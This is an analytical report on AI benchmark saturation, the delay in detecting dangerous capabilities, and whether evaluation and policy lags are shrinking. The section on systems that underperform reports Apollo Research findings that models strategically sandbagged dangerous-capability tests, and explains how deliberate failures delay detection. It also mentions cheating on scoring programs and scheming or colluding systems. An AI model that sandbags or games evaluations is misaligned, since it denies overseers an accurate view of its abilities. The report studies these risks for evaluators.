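A question helps to compare models only if some of them get it wrong. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how easy questions stop being useful first. As models improve, a growing share of the test consists of questions that every leading model answers correctly, and only the remaining questions distinguish them.

The physics benchmark CritPt v2 was already partly solved on the day it came out. Seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 research-level problems in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis scores models only on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra solved 72% of those. If it also solved all 30 easy problems, its score on the full set would be 84%. Dropping the easy problems widens the gaps between models' scores without requiring new questions, but each remaining problem is then worth 2.5 points, so luck matters more.

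Publishing a benchmark shortens its useful life, because the questions may end up in models' training data, as seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified. Developers can also make a test less useful even if it has never leaked. If they try ten versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, and do this for every release, they gradually fit their models to that test.

A model that knew everything would score below 100% on a benchmark with mistakes in its answer key. A review of MMLU estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may just mean that a model gives more of the wrong answers in the key.

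### An index of saturation

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) was the first large survey of benchmark saturation, covering 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision. A large fraction had quickly neared saturation, and many others had never been widely used. Scores often rose in unforeseen bursts, which makes it hard to predict from past scores when a benchmark will need replacing.

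That survey had no numerical definition of saturation, but *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides one. It defines a benchmark as saturated, regardless of human performance, if its scores can't reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable in practice. If the best models are bunched together well below that score, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

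Their index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's, s₅, both written as fractions:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error, the amount by which chance alone would typically change the gap between the two scores:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

Here n_eff is an "effective" number of questions, which Akhtar and colleagues set to the square root of the actual number. S is 1 if the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated if S is at least 0.7.

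Suppose the best model scores 0.95 and the fifth-best 0.90 on a test with 400 questions. The effective size is 20, so the standard error is √(0.1375 / 20), or 0.083. R is 0.05 / 0.083, or 0.60, and S is about 0.695, just under the cut-off. With 10,000 questions and the same scores, the effective size is 100, the standard error falls to 0.037, R rises to 1.35, and S is about 0.16.

So the same five-point gap leaves one test on the edge of saturation and the other far from it. This makes sense up to a point, because a gap that holds over 10,000 questions is less likely to be luck. But the ordinary formula for a standard error divides by the real number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, and the 400-question example shows how much depends on that choice:

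| Effective size of a 400-question test | R | S | Akhtar and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (length ignored) | 0.13 | 0.98 | very high saturation |
| 20 (square root) | 0.60 | 0.70 | moderate |
| 400 (real length) | 2.70 | 0.0007 | very low |

A gap of 2.7 standard errors is statistically significant by the usual standard, but this test scores just short of saturated on the index.

Akhtar and colleagues ran the same check on their whole collection, and the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changed. The rank correlation with the original order (1 would mean an identical order) was 0.88 when they ignored length and 0.92 when they used the real length. But only 23% and 18% of the benchmarks, respectively, kept the same label out of five. When they compared the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth-best, the correlation was again 0.92, and 48%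 kept their label. The index is therefore a good guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but a poor guide to how many are saturated.

The index also covers only half of the definition, because it measures how close together the top models are but treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly add new questions to keep them out of training data, has an S of 0.99 even though its leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues regard that as stagnation, but the index alone can't distinguish it from MATH-500, a mathematics test with an S of 0.92, where the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Humanity's Last Exam had an S of 0.22, with 11.4 points between the first and fifth models.

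### Sixty benchmarks compared

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had up-to-date scores, and added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. By their index, 29 of the final 60 were saturated, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9.

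About 43% of the benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, but the index's trend with age was not statistically significant. In an analysis of all the factors together, however, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. The sample may understate the effect of age, because it is less likely to include old benchmarks that developers have stopped reporting. Part of the effect of length comes from the formula, which gives longer tests a lower S.

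Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, still distinguished between the best models years after the benchmarks were released. But crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from who wrote the questions. Expert-written benchmarks can also become saturated, as MATH-500 has.

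Keeping the test questions or answers private gave no measurable protection against saturation. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers not to rely on privacy alone. That advice is reasonable, but their evidence for it is very limited because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Four benchmarks drawn at random from this collection would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time, so even if none of the private ones had been saturated, the count could hardly have shown that privacy helps.

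Keeping a benchmark's questions private prevents models from memorising the answers, but it doesn't make the questions any harder. A private test can therefore give trustworthy scores and still stop being useful once models improve enough to reach the top. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market of AI companies, testers and customers. Hiding the questions and how they were weighted brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but moved them further apart on a few. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence about real companies. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of Artificial Analysis's index.

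Several other supposed safeguards against saturation did no better. Tests that require a written answer were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests appeared more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average, which may explain the difference.

### Stricter scoring

A change in scoring can sometimes make a saturated test useful again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered between 96% and 98% correctly, so by ordinary scoring the test was nearly saturated when it came out.

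The 544 questions form 136 groups of four variations on a theme. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across a group and over repeated attempts, the top five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, and the range between them grew from two points to twelve. Chance has more influence on the strict score because it is based on groups rather than single questions, but Akhtar and colleagues' index still falls from about 0.85 to 0.48.

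Small differences in reliability grow when every answer has to be right. If errors are independent, a model with 98% accuracy has a 92% chance of getting four answers in a row right, while a model with 96% accuracy has an 85% chance. But scoring this strictly doesn't show whether a model can do anything harder, so it can't replace a more difficult test.

### Whether benchmark makers can keep pace

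The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warns that evaluations meant to be challenging for years now saturate in months. Its leading example is Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose 30 percentage points in one year.

That gain shows how quickly a hard test can become easier for models, but the exam was still far from saturated. The top five models' scores were well apart, and the leader scored below 40%. GPQA is a better example of a saturated test, and it took about two years to reach that point. The report's warning fits cybersecurity tests better. According to Virtual Uncle, the report's figures for those tests show a rise from 15% to 93% in a single year.

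One way to keep a benchmark useful for longer is to make it harder at launch. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) considers a benchmark "already dead" if the top model scores 80% at launch, and recommends a first score between 0.1% and 10%. It also cites a more extreme suggestion from Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, to write tests so hard that models would still score zero after improving threefold. MMLU and GPQA both lasted for years after starting at around 40%, so a low first score isn't essential. A test that starts at zero also gives no warning of progress until the first success.

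In an Epoch AI podcast, Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski argue that benchmark makers can keep up. They accept that harder tests cost more, but say that knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI grows more powerful. Burnham suggests judging the cost as a share of AI companies' revenue. He thinks that if someone wants a task done and can't get a model to do it after half a day of serious attempts, that task could become a benchmark today.

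Spending more on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that it will stay useful for longer. The podcast's host objects that models may solve a test during the six months it takes to build. Burnham would publish a few sample tasks first and drop the project if models solve them. Adamczewski adds that many people can write tasks in parallel and that AI tools speed up the work. He guesses that the tools make him twice as fast.

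Adamczewski also favours tasks whose difficulty can increase almost without limit. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model receives the documentation for a program and a working copy whose code it can't read, and must write a program that behaves identically. The original programs could in principle range from ten-line utilities to systems with tens of millions of lines. Yet many early tasks became too easy while he was still building the benchmark. The hardest tasks at the time of the recording involved roughly 100,000 lines. No model had finished those, but his best guess was that models would succeed if allowed to generate more text.

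Stanford bases its warning on how quickly scores have risen on existing tests, while Epoch AI bases its optimism on what its staff think they could build with more money and better tools. Epoch AI makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in their future, but its staff also know the practical obstacles first-hand. Both could be right, since tests can become too easy for new models within months even if researchers have a replacement ready each time.

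A team that starts building the next test the day it releases the current one will leave a gap only if building takes longer than the current test stays useful. A six-month project would leave no gap after a test that lasts a year. ASVspoof 5 took two and a half years to build, which would be far too long for replacing a test that lasts only as long as GPQA did, unless several teams worked in rotation.

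AI tools make benchmarks faster to build, but benchmarks also stop being useful sooner as models improve. Burnham says AI helps least with finding good problems. Each problem in Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems must interest mathematicians and have a solution that a computer can check, and he hasn't been impressed with models' suggestions.

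## The delay between crossing a danger threshold and detecting it

Even a developer with good tests can find out late that an AI system has become dangerous. The detection lag is the time between a system crossing a capability threshold and a test showing that it has. Researchers study this lag with mathematical models because, unlike the lags in earlier sections, it can't be measured from public documents. Nobody knows when a system crossed the threshold unless a test detects it immediately. Paolo Bova and colleagues at Teesside University built one such model in 2024, and Bova followed it with a simulation in 2025.

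### A model of imperfect tests

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place all tests on a single scale of danger, y. For hacking, the scale might run from finding a password in a file to shutting down a power grid without help. A system fails every test above its true level. It may also fail some tests below that level, for instance if the testers chose a poor prompt. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which the system passed a test, so it can be too low but never too high.

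The sensitivity of the tests, r(y), is how well they cover the scale near a level y. On a short stretch of the scale near u, with length du, the chance that a test reveals the system's ability is about r(u) du. If r is 1, the chance on a stretch of length 0.1 is about 10%.

Suppose the danger threshold is y* and the system's true level has risen past it to y. The evaluators miss the crossing only if every test between y* and y fails to reveal the ability. With r = 1 and a distance of 1, ten stretches of 0.1 would all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A hundred stretches of 0.01 would all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. As the stretches get shorter, the result approaches e⁻¹, or 36.8%. The general formula, with the integral running from y* to y, is

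chance of detection = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du).

Only tests at or above the threshold count in this formula. Passing an easier test shows that the system is getting closer to the threshold, but not that it has crossed it.

The bias is the average estimate minus the true level:

bias = E[ŷ | y] − y.

The bias is negative because the estimate never exceeds the truth (the paper calls it positive, apparently referring to its size). If r equals k everywhere, the size of the bias is (1 − e^(−ky)) / k, which approaches 1/k as the system becomes more capable. With k = 2, the estimate ends up half a unit too low on average.

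### From doublings to months

The formula gives the lag in units of ability. To convert it into months, let one unit be a doubling of the time horizon. With r = 1 per doubling, detection is as likely as not when

1 − e^(−x) = 0.5,

which gives x = ln 2, or 0.69 doublings. That is 4.9 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 2.5 months if it doubles every 3.6. In both cases the system's horizon is by then 2^0.69, or 1.6, times the threshold. Faster progress shortens the delay on the calendar but doesn't change how much ability the system gains before anyone notices.

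| r per doubling | Months to a 50% chance, 7-month doubling | Months to a 50% chance, 3.6-month doubling | Months to a 90% chance, 7-month doubling | Months to a 90% chance, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 16.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 5.0 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

These values of r are invented. Bova and colleagues considered estimating r for real evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, but found it too difficult and left it for later work. The model is therefore better for comparing testing methods than for predicting dates.

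The shorter delay also depends on having the tests ready and running them continuously. If a step takes a fixed number of months, capabilities grow more during it when progress is faster. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, appeared ten months after o3's release. In ten months, the time horizon grows 2.7-fold if it doubles every seven months, but 6.9-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Time-horizon evaluations are much less of a problem. METR needs at least one or two weeks for one, and two weeks is only about an eighth of a doubling at the faster pace.

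A planner may want a deadline for detection instead of an average delay. *CENTRY* (2026), a separate model for estimating AI risk over time, gives a way to calculate one from a limit on the average. If the average delay is at most D, the chance of detection within D/δ is at least 1 − δ. For 90% confidence, δ is 0.1, so the deadline is ten times the limit on the average.

The rule is very cautious. With r = 1 at every level, the average delay is one doubling, so the rule allows ten doublings, while the table's 90% figures correspond to only 2.3. The deadline is also only as reliable as the assumptions behind D, which users would have to check against real data.

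### Gaps between the tests

Bova and colleagues worked through several examples on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. They compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other (r = 2 and r = 0.5). Detection lagged the crossing by an average of 0.5 steps with the more sensitive tests and 1.5 steps with the weaker ones, which missed the crossing altogether in just under 10% of cases.

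They then let the sensitivity of both sets fall to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if the evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. The first set now missed about 10% of crossings and the second about 40%. The average lag of the second set fell from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but that average leaves out the missed crossings, which is the same mistake as averaging only completed lags. If the missed crossings are counted as still waiting to be detected, the formula gives a median lag that rises from 1.4 steps to 2.9.

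Both sets did even worse when the threshold was beyond the point where tests become sparse. They missed more than 80% of crossings because almost none of their sensitivity was in that range.

Putting nearly all the effort above level 6 lets evaluators see little of a system's progress toward the threshold, so they have less time to prepare and less reason to pay for better tests. Sensitive tests above that level usually still detect the crossing, but about one step later than even coverage would. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the level of the best current systems and tests for more severe dangers.

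Competition could undermine that plan. In one of their simulations, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for releasing products grow. The estimates are accurate for a while but become far too low just past the threshold. In that case, years of accurate estimates would be poor evidence that the next one is accurate.

### What a limited budget does

In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) ran a simulation based on data from METR's first time-horizon study. The simulation starts by forecasting ability at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030, assuming that the time horizon doubles about every seven months. Each forecast is a full success curve whose slope is the average of the slopes in METR's data.

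The next ingredient is cost. In the same data, a task that took a person twice as long typically cost about twice as much to run on an AI system, after an adjustment for failed attempts, which tend to be cheaper. Bova defines a full evaluation as one with tasks ranging from those the system should pass 90% of the time to those it should pass 10% of the time, spread evenly over the doublings in between. Evaluators who can't afford all of it drop the hardest tasks first. If L₁₀₀ is the longest task in the full evaluation and L₀ the shortest, a share *s* of the full budget pays for tasks up to

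L = L₀ + s × (L₁₀₀ − L₀).

The invented system used earlier to explain time horizons had a horizon of 64 minutes. Its full evaluation would run from five-minute tasks to tasks of 13.5 hours. Half the budget would pay for tasks up to 6.8 hours, and a tenth for tasks up to about 86 minutes. Cutting the budget by 90% would therefore remove only 44% of the tasks, but they are the ones nearest to a danger threshold that the system hasn't reached.

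Bova compared two ways of scoring what remains. The first is METR's fitted success curve. The second adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving more weight to harder levels. It imitates developers' common practice of reporting the share of tasks solved and treating some tasks as more serious than others.

The weighted score can miss a dangerous system if evaluators drop the harder levels. Suppose there are three levels with weights of 10, 20 and 30, and a system exactly at the danger threshold passes 90%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at each. Its score is 9 + 10 + 3 = 22, which becomes the danger mark. If the evaluators drop the hardest level, the same system scores 19 and appears safe. It would have to improve to, for example, 95% and 62.5% on the remaining levels to score 22. If they drop the middle level too, the highest possible score is 10, so no system can reach the mark.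 When only the hardest level is dropped, a fitted curve can still locate the 50% point from the other two.

The simulation's threshold was a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, which is about 291 hours of work, or more than seven 40-hour weeks. The equivalent weighted score was about 62.5.

In repeated simulated evaluations, the fitted curve detected the crossing at about the right time even after large budget cuts. The weighted score did so only with close to the full budget. On smaller budgets it detected the crossing late, and deeper cuts made it more likely to miss the crossing for the whole period up to 2030. Bova recommends wider use of the fitted curve, which requires evaluators to record each task's difficulty.

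That is good advice, but the comparison favored the fitted curve. The simulated systems' successes and failures followed exactly the type of curve that the method fits, and the difficulty of the tasks was known. The weighted score also had to reach the same mark after the hard tasks were gone. Evaluators might avoid much of the weighted score's lag by lowering the mark to match the remaining tasks, though they too would need to know how difficult the tasks were.

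### One scale of danger

AI systems are much better at some kinds of work than others, so no single scale can rank them on every danger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure to tasks such as self-driving and operating a computer. METR reports that horizons differ between domains but show similar exponential growth, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

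The growth rate may differ too. The three measures on which Epoch AI found that progress had sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. A doubling time of 3.6 months for software therefore doesn't reliably indicate how fast systems are improving at persuasion or laboratory biology.

The lag is longest when developers test the wrong ability. If no test covers the dangerous one, then in the model r is zero and there is no chance of detection, however sensitive the other tests are. Separate tests can also miss a dangerous combination of abilities, because a system could stay below the threshold on each test. Bova and colleagues note that the greatest risks come from systems that combine abilities such as long-term planning, scheming and colluding with other systems.

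### Uncertain task difficulty

Both models require evaluators to know how hard each test is. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of METR's 228 tasks, an expert supplied the human completion time because timed attempts were unavailable or unusable. If the recorded times are too short, the measured horizon is also too short, and evaluators detect the crossing late. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would delay detection by 8.4 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or by 4.3 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

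Times that are too long, as METR's may be because the people it times don't know the code, make the alarm early instead.

The choice of tasks also affects the delay. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. For a system in GPT-5's position, the older tasks would have delayed detection by a little over two months at the faster pace.

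### Systems that underperform

The formula also relies on tests failing independently of one another. This is unrealistic if they share a weakness, such as poor scaffolding or vulnerability to a system that deliberately does badly. Suppose a common fault disables every test in half of all evaluations, and r is 2 in the other half. The average sensitivity is still 1, but the chance of detection never exceeds 50%, however far past the threshold the system goes.

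Bova and colleagues cite Apollo Research evaluations in which models strategically underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. They expect tests to be less sensitive at higher levels of danger if systems have a reason to hide what they can do. Training could make this worse, because discouraging behaviour that looks dangerous may leave systems with similar abilities that are harder to detect.

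Fitting a curve doesn't correct for a system that deliberately fails hard tasks while passing easy ones, because those failures shift the curve towards shorter tasks. If the measured horizon is half the true one, detection comes one doubling time late. The 2025 simulation didn't include this problem, and Bova lists as a next step measuring how results depend on the effort spent drawing out a system's abilities.

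Cheating can cause the opposite error, a false alarm, because a system that exploits a flaw in the scoring program can appear to pass a task it hasn't done. The 2024 model rules out false alarms by assumption.

### Beyond the hardest task

In the simulation, each evaluation was built around a forecast of the system's ability, so the evaluators always knew roughly which tasks they needed. Real evaluators may not have tasks that are hard enough. They then have to extend the fitted curve past their data, and the result depends on how difficulty increases with task length in that range. If longer tasks are hardly any harder, as Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes, the true horizon is longer than the estimate and the evaluators detect the crossing late. If difficulty rises unusually steeply, theestimate is too high and they report a crossing too early.

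The estimates are imprecise even near the top of the existing tasks' range. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the faster pace. An evaluator couldn't have judged with any confidence whether that model had crossed a threshold of, say, 24 hours.

The simulation's threshold of 291 hours is 18 times the 16-hour limit of reliable measurement with METR's older tasks.

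There may also be less time to prepare than the simulation allowed. If time horizons doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in early 2025, systems would reach the threshold around the start of 2030. If the roughly 40-hour horizon of November 2026 keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach it about ten months later, in the autumn of 2027.

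## Whether the lags are shrinking

Time horizons now double about twice as fast as they did in the years up to 2025, so evaluators and lawmakers would have to halve their delays to stay as close behind as before. The lags for speech, images, code and language models look shorter overall for capabilities that arrived in 2022 or later, but much of this apparent improvement depends on which dates and cases are compared.

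### The pooled lags

The table groups the cases by capability date. For code, each lag runs from the ability or model that the test's makers wanted to measure, not from Copilot's release. Where a lag is known only to be "at most" some number of months, the table uses that number. For laws, the lag runs from the capability to the day the law first took effect. The EU AI Act appears three times because its labelling duties, its duties for general-purpose models and its ban on nudification apps began on different dates.

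| Lag | Capability date | Cases | Median (months) | Range | All lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | before 2022 | 6 | 2.5 | −12 to 66 | −12, 0, 2, 3, 26, 66 |
| Nominal | 2022 or later | 8 | −10 | −42 to 13 | −42, −32, −28, −15, −5, 0, 12, 13 |
| Effective | before 2022 | 6 | 12 | −6 to 31 | −6, 10, 12, 12, 16, 31 |
| Effective | 2022 or later | 17 | 3 | 0 to 19 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 6, 7, 10, 10, 12, 14, 19 |
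| Policy | before 2022 | 6 | 42 | 18 to 90 | 18, 20, 24, 60, 71, 90 |
| Policy | 2022 or later | 8 | 25.5 | 9 to 48 | 9, 11, 13, 18, 33, 37, 38, 48 |

The policy rows leave out the NO FAKES Act, which Congress had not adopted by April 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027. They also leave out the US government's classified testing process, because it is unclear whether the agencies met their deadline.

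All three medians fell, but 51 hand-picked lags can't support a significance test. The lags also overlap, since three of the six early effective lags end with the same speech contest and three of the later ones come from GPT-4.

The fall in the nominal median is mostly an artefact. The lags of −42, −32 and −28 months all come from detectors built in 2019, which count as early tests for ChatGPT, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. A nominal lag of this kind becomes more negative with every new generation of systems, even if nobody builds another test. Without those three cases, the later median is zero, close to the earlier median of 2.5 months.

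### Changing the capability date

The change in the median lag depends heavily on the starting point used for the code tests. Suppose the lags for all six kinds of code test are measured from Copilot, as in the first table on code, instead of from the abilities the tests were built for. If Copilot is dated from its preview in June 2021, the tests belong to the earlier group, and the median nominal lag falls from 26 months to −28. If Copilot is dated from its general release in June 2022, the tests belong to the later group, and the median falls only from 3 months to 0.

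For law, a different start date can reverse the trend. The lags for the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU's nudification ban are measured from June 2019, when DeepNude went on sale. But fake nudes arguably became a mass problem only after Stable Diffusion made image generation cheap in August 2022. Measured from then, the two laws took 33 and 52 months instead of 71 and 90, and both belong to the later group. The median policy lag then rises from 22 months to 33.

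### Unfinished cases

Leaving out unfinished cases also makes recent lags look short. Suppose that four new capabilities appear every January, and that test makers always take 4, 10, 20 and 40 months to cover them. Nothing improves from year to year. In December 2026, a researcher who averages the completed lags would find this:

| Capabilities from | Months elapsed | Completed lags | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
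| January 2022 | 59 | 4, 10, 20, 40 | 15 |
| January 2024 | 35 | 4, 10, 20 | 10 |
| January 2026 | 11 | 4, 10 | 7 |

Test makers had covered two of the four capabilities from each year within 11 months, so the lag does not appear to be shrinking when every year's group is compared at the same age. This comparison is the simplest correction to the median lag, which appears to halve in four years.

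The same correction removes most of the apparent shortening of policy lags. The later lags start between August 2022 and January 2023. By December 2026, each capability involved had existed for at least 47 months, but none for the 60, 71 or 90 months that three of the earlier laws took. Among laws that took effect within 47 months, the median lag is 20 months for the earlier group and 18 for the later one. The median for all later laws in effect is 25.5 months, and adding the two not yet in effect raises it to 33 by the Kaplan–Meier method.

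The evidence that effective lags have shrunk is stronger. Ten of the later effective lags are for capabilities from before April 2024, which have had at least 33 months to show a long lag. Their median is 2.5 months, compared with 12 months for the six earlier ones. The comparison is fair because all six earlier lags were complete within 31 months.

It still leaves out systems that nobody tested. After its May 2026 update, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. The four completed lags for coding agents are 0, 0, 3 and 7 months, with a median of 1.5 months. If the lags for the three missing models all turned out to be longer than 7 months, the median of the seven lags would be 7 months.

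### Detectors

The improvement in effective lags comes largely from images. The median lag fell from 12 months to 2.5 for image generators, but only from 16 to 15.5 for speech. The main speech contests run years apart and take a long time to prepare, whereas a research group can download a new image generator and test a detector on its pictures within weeks. Text has only one early case, GPT-2, and its samples came out before the full model.

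But these lags are measured only up to the first test, whether or not the detector passes it, so testers have mainly become faster at finding that image detectors fail. Measuring how long it takes to get a working detector would require an agreed pass mark and repeated tests of the same detectors, but so far the data and the entrants have both changed with each contest or benchmark.

### Benchmarks built ahead of the models

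The best evidence for shrinking lags comes from benchmarks published before any model could do well on them. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is one. Its first three tiers contain about 300 mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Every model scored under 2% in November 2024, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog.

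A fourth and hardest tier followed, dated July 2025, with 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 88%. On 12 September, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem still unsolved by AI, and that Epoch AI now considered Tier 4 saturated, 14 months after the dataset's date.

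OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason for caution about its own models' scores. That arrangement can't explain why the test became easy, since an Anthropic model scored the 88%. Errors in the test are a bigger problem for anyone using it as a warning. An Epoch AI audit found small but critical mistakes in 42% of the original problems, and all scores rose on the corrected version released in June 2026. A model with the right answer could have lost points on the old version, so the benchmark probably showed progress somewhat late.

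ARC-AGI-3 did not last as long. Its turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported that leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

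That score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, and the best score that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month was 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2. The setups differ mainly in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

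GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, had scored 99.9% on the adapted setup by 3 September, compared with 62.7% on the standard one. At medium reasoning effort, the figures were 98.4% and 38.6%. Models therefore passed ARC-AGI-3 within six months of its launch on the adapted setup, but had still not passed it after eight months on the standard one. The standard setup makes it easier to compare companies' models fairly, but the adapted score is the better guide to when an ability appeared, because it is closer to the most the model can do.

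Anyone who followed only the official scores would have had very little warning of Astra's near-perfect score. In late July, five weeks before that score appeared, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own settings.

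The ability also spread beyond the largest companies within the year. In a separate competition, whose winning programs are open source and can run offline, the best entry scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). On the older ARC-AGI-2, the top score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25%.

Building a test before models can pass it is not new, so neither benchmark proves that test makers have become quicker. Test makers are still ahead of models, but by less time than before. Models took 13 to 39 months to match people on the four earlier benchmarks from GLUE to GPQA Diamond, but only six months on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup.

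How useful such a warning is depends on how long it takes to act on it. A company can change its safeguards in weeks, so six months may be plenty, but a legislature usually needs longer. The shortest policy lag in the pooled table is nine months, from ChatGPT's release to when China's rules for generative AI took effect, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less time than that on the adapted setup. FrontierMath's first version gave 22 months' notice before its hardest successor was saturated, but four of the eight later rules took longer than that.

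The subject of a test matters too. Early notice is worth more for biology than for puzzle games, where progress doesn't call for new laws, but the biology tests arrived when leading models could already score highly on them. Mathematics tests are easier to produce early because their makers can draw on a large supply of problems that are also hard for people, and a computer can often check the answers. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an extreme case, a benchmark of 68 significant problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, each translated into the language of the proof checker Lean. Any score above zero will require new mathematics. Weapons biology has no comparable supply of unsolved problems that can be tested safely.

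### Lags measured in progress

The next table shows how much the time horizon grows during each lag, at the older doubling time of seven months and the newer one of 3.6 months.

| Lag | Doublings at 7 months | Growth | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.43 | 1.3-fold | 0.83 | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 0.86 | 1.8-fold | 1.67 | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 1.71 | 3.3-fold | 3.33 | 10-fold |
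| 24 months | 3.43 | 11-fold | 6.67 | 102-fold |

When the doubling time drops from 7 months to 3.6, a lag has to shrink by 49% to span the same number of doublings. The effective lag for image generators fell by 79%, which would be more than enough, but the one for speech fell by 3%. Even without correcting for unfinished cases, the pooled policy lag fell by only 39%, so measured in doublings it grew from 6.0 to 7.1.

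These comparisons assume that every field sped up as much as software did, but voice cloning may well have improved more slowly. They are more reliable for rules about general-purpose models. Evidence from outside METR's tasks also suggests a fast pace. Ho and colleagues converted the trend across 38 benchmarks into time horizons and found a doubling time of around five months, though their formula gives closer to four. If time horizons double every five months, they grow 2.3-fold during a six-month lag.

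The warning from benchmarks looks steadier when measured in doublings. GPQA Diamond's 13 months were 1.9 doublings at the older pace, and ARC-AGI-3's six months were 1.7 at the newer one. Test makers seem to be aiming about as far ahead of the models as before, but the models catch up sooner. That doesn't help a committee that needs a year to write a rule, because the warning is still shorter in months.

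Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress either, since Nguyen and Fithian found that some stretches of the scale are much easier for models than others. Progress may also be slower in ordinary work. Naam points out that the length of tasks AI could handle at 80% reliability in OpenAI's research grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that is the better measure of what AI can do in practice, the growth figures in the table are too high.

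### Faster progress at Anthropic

Public models may also understate the pace. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had staff inside Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed some 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

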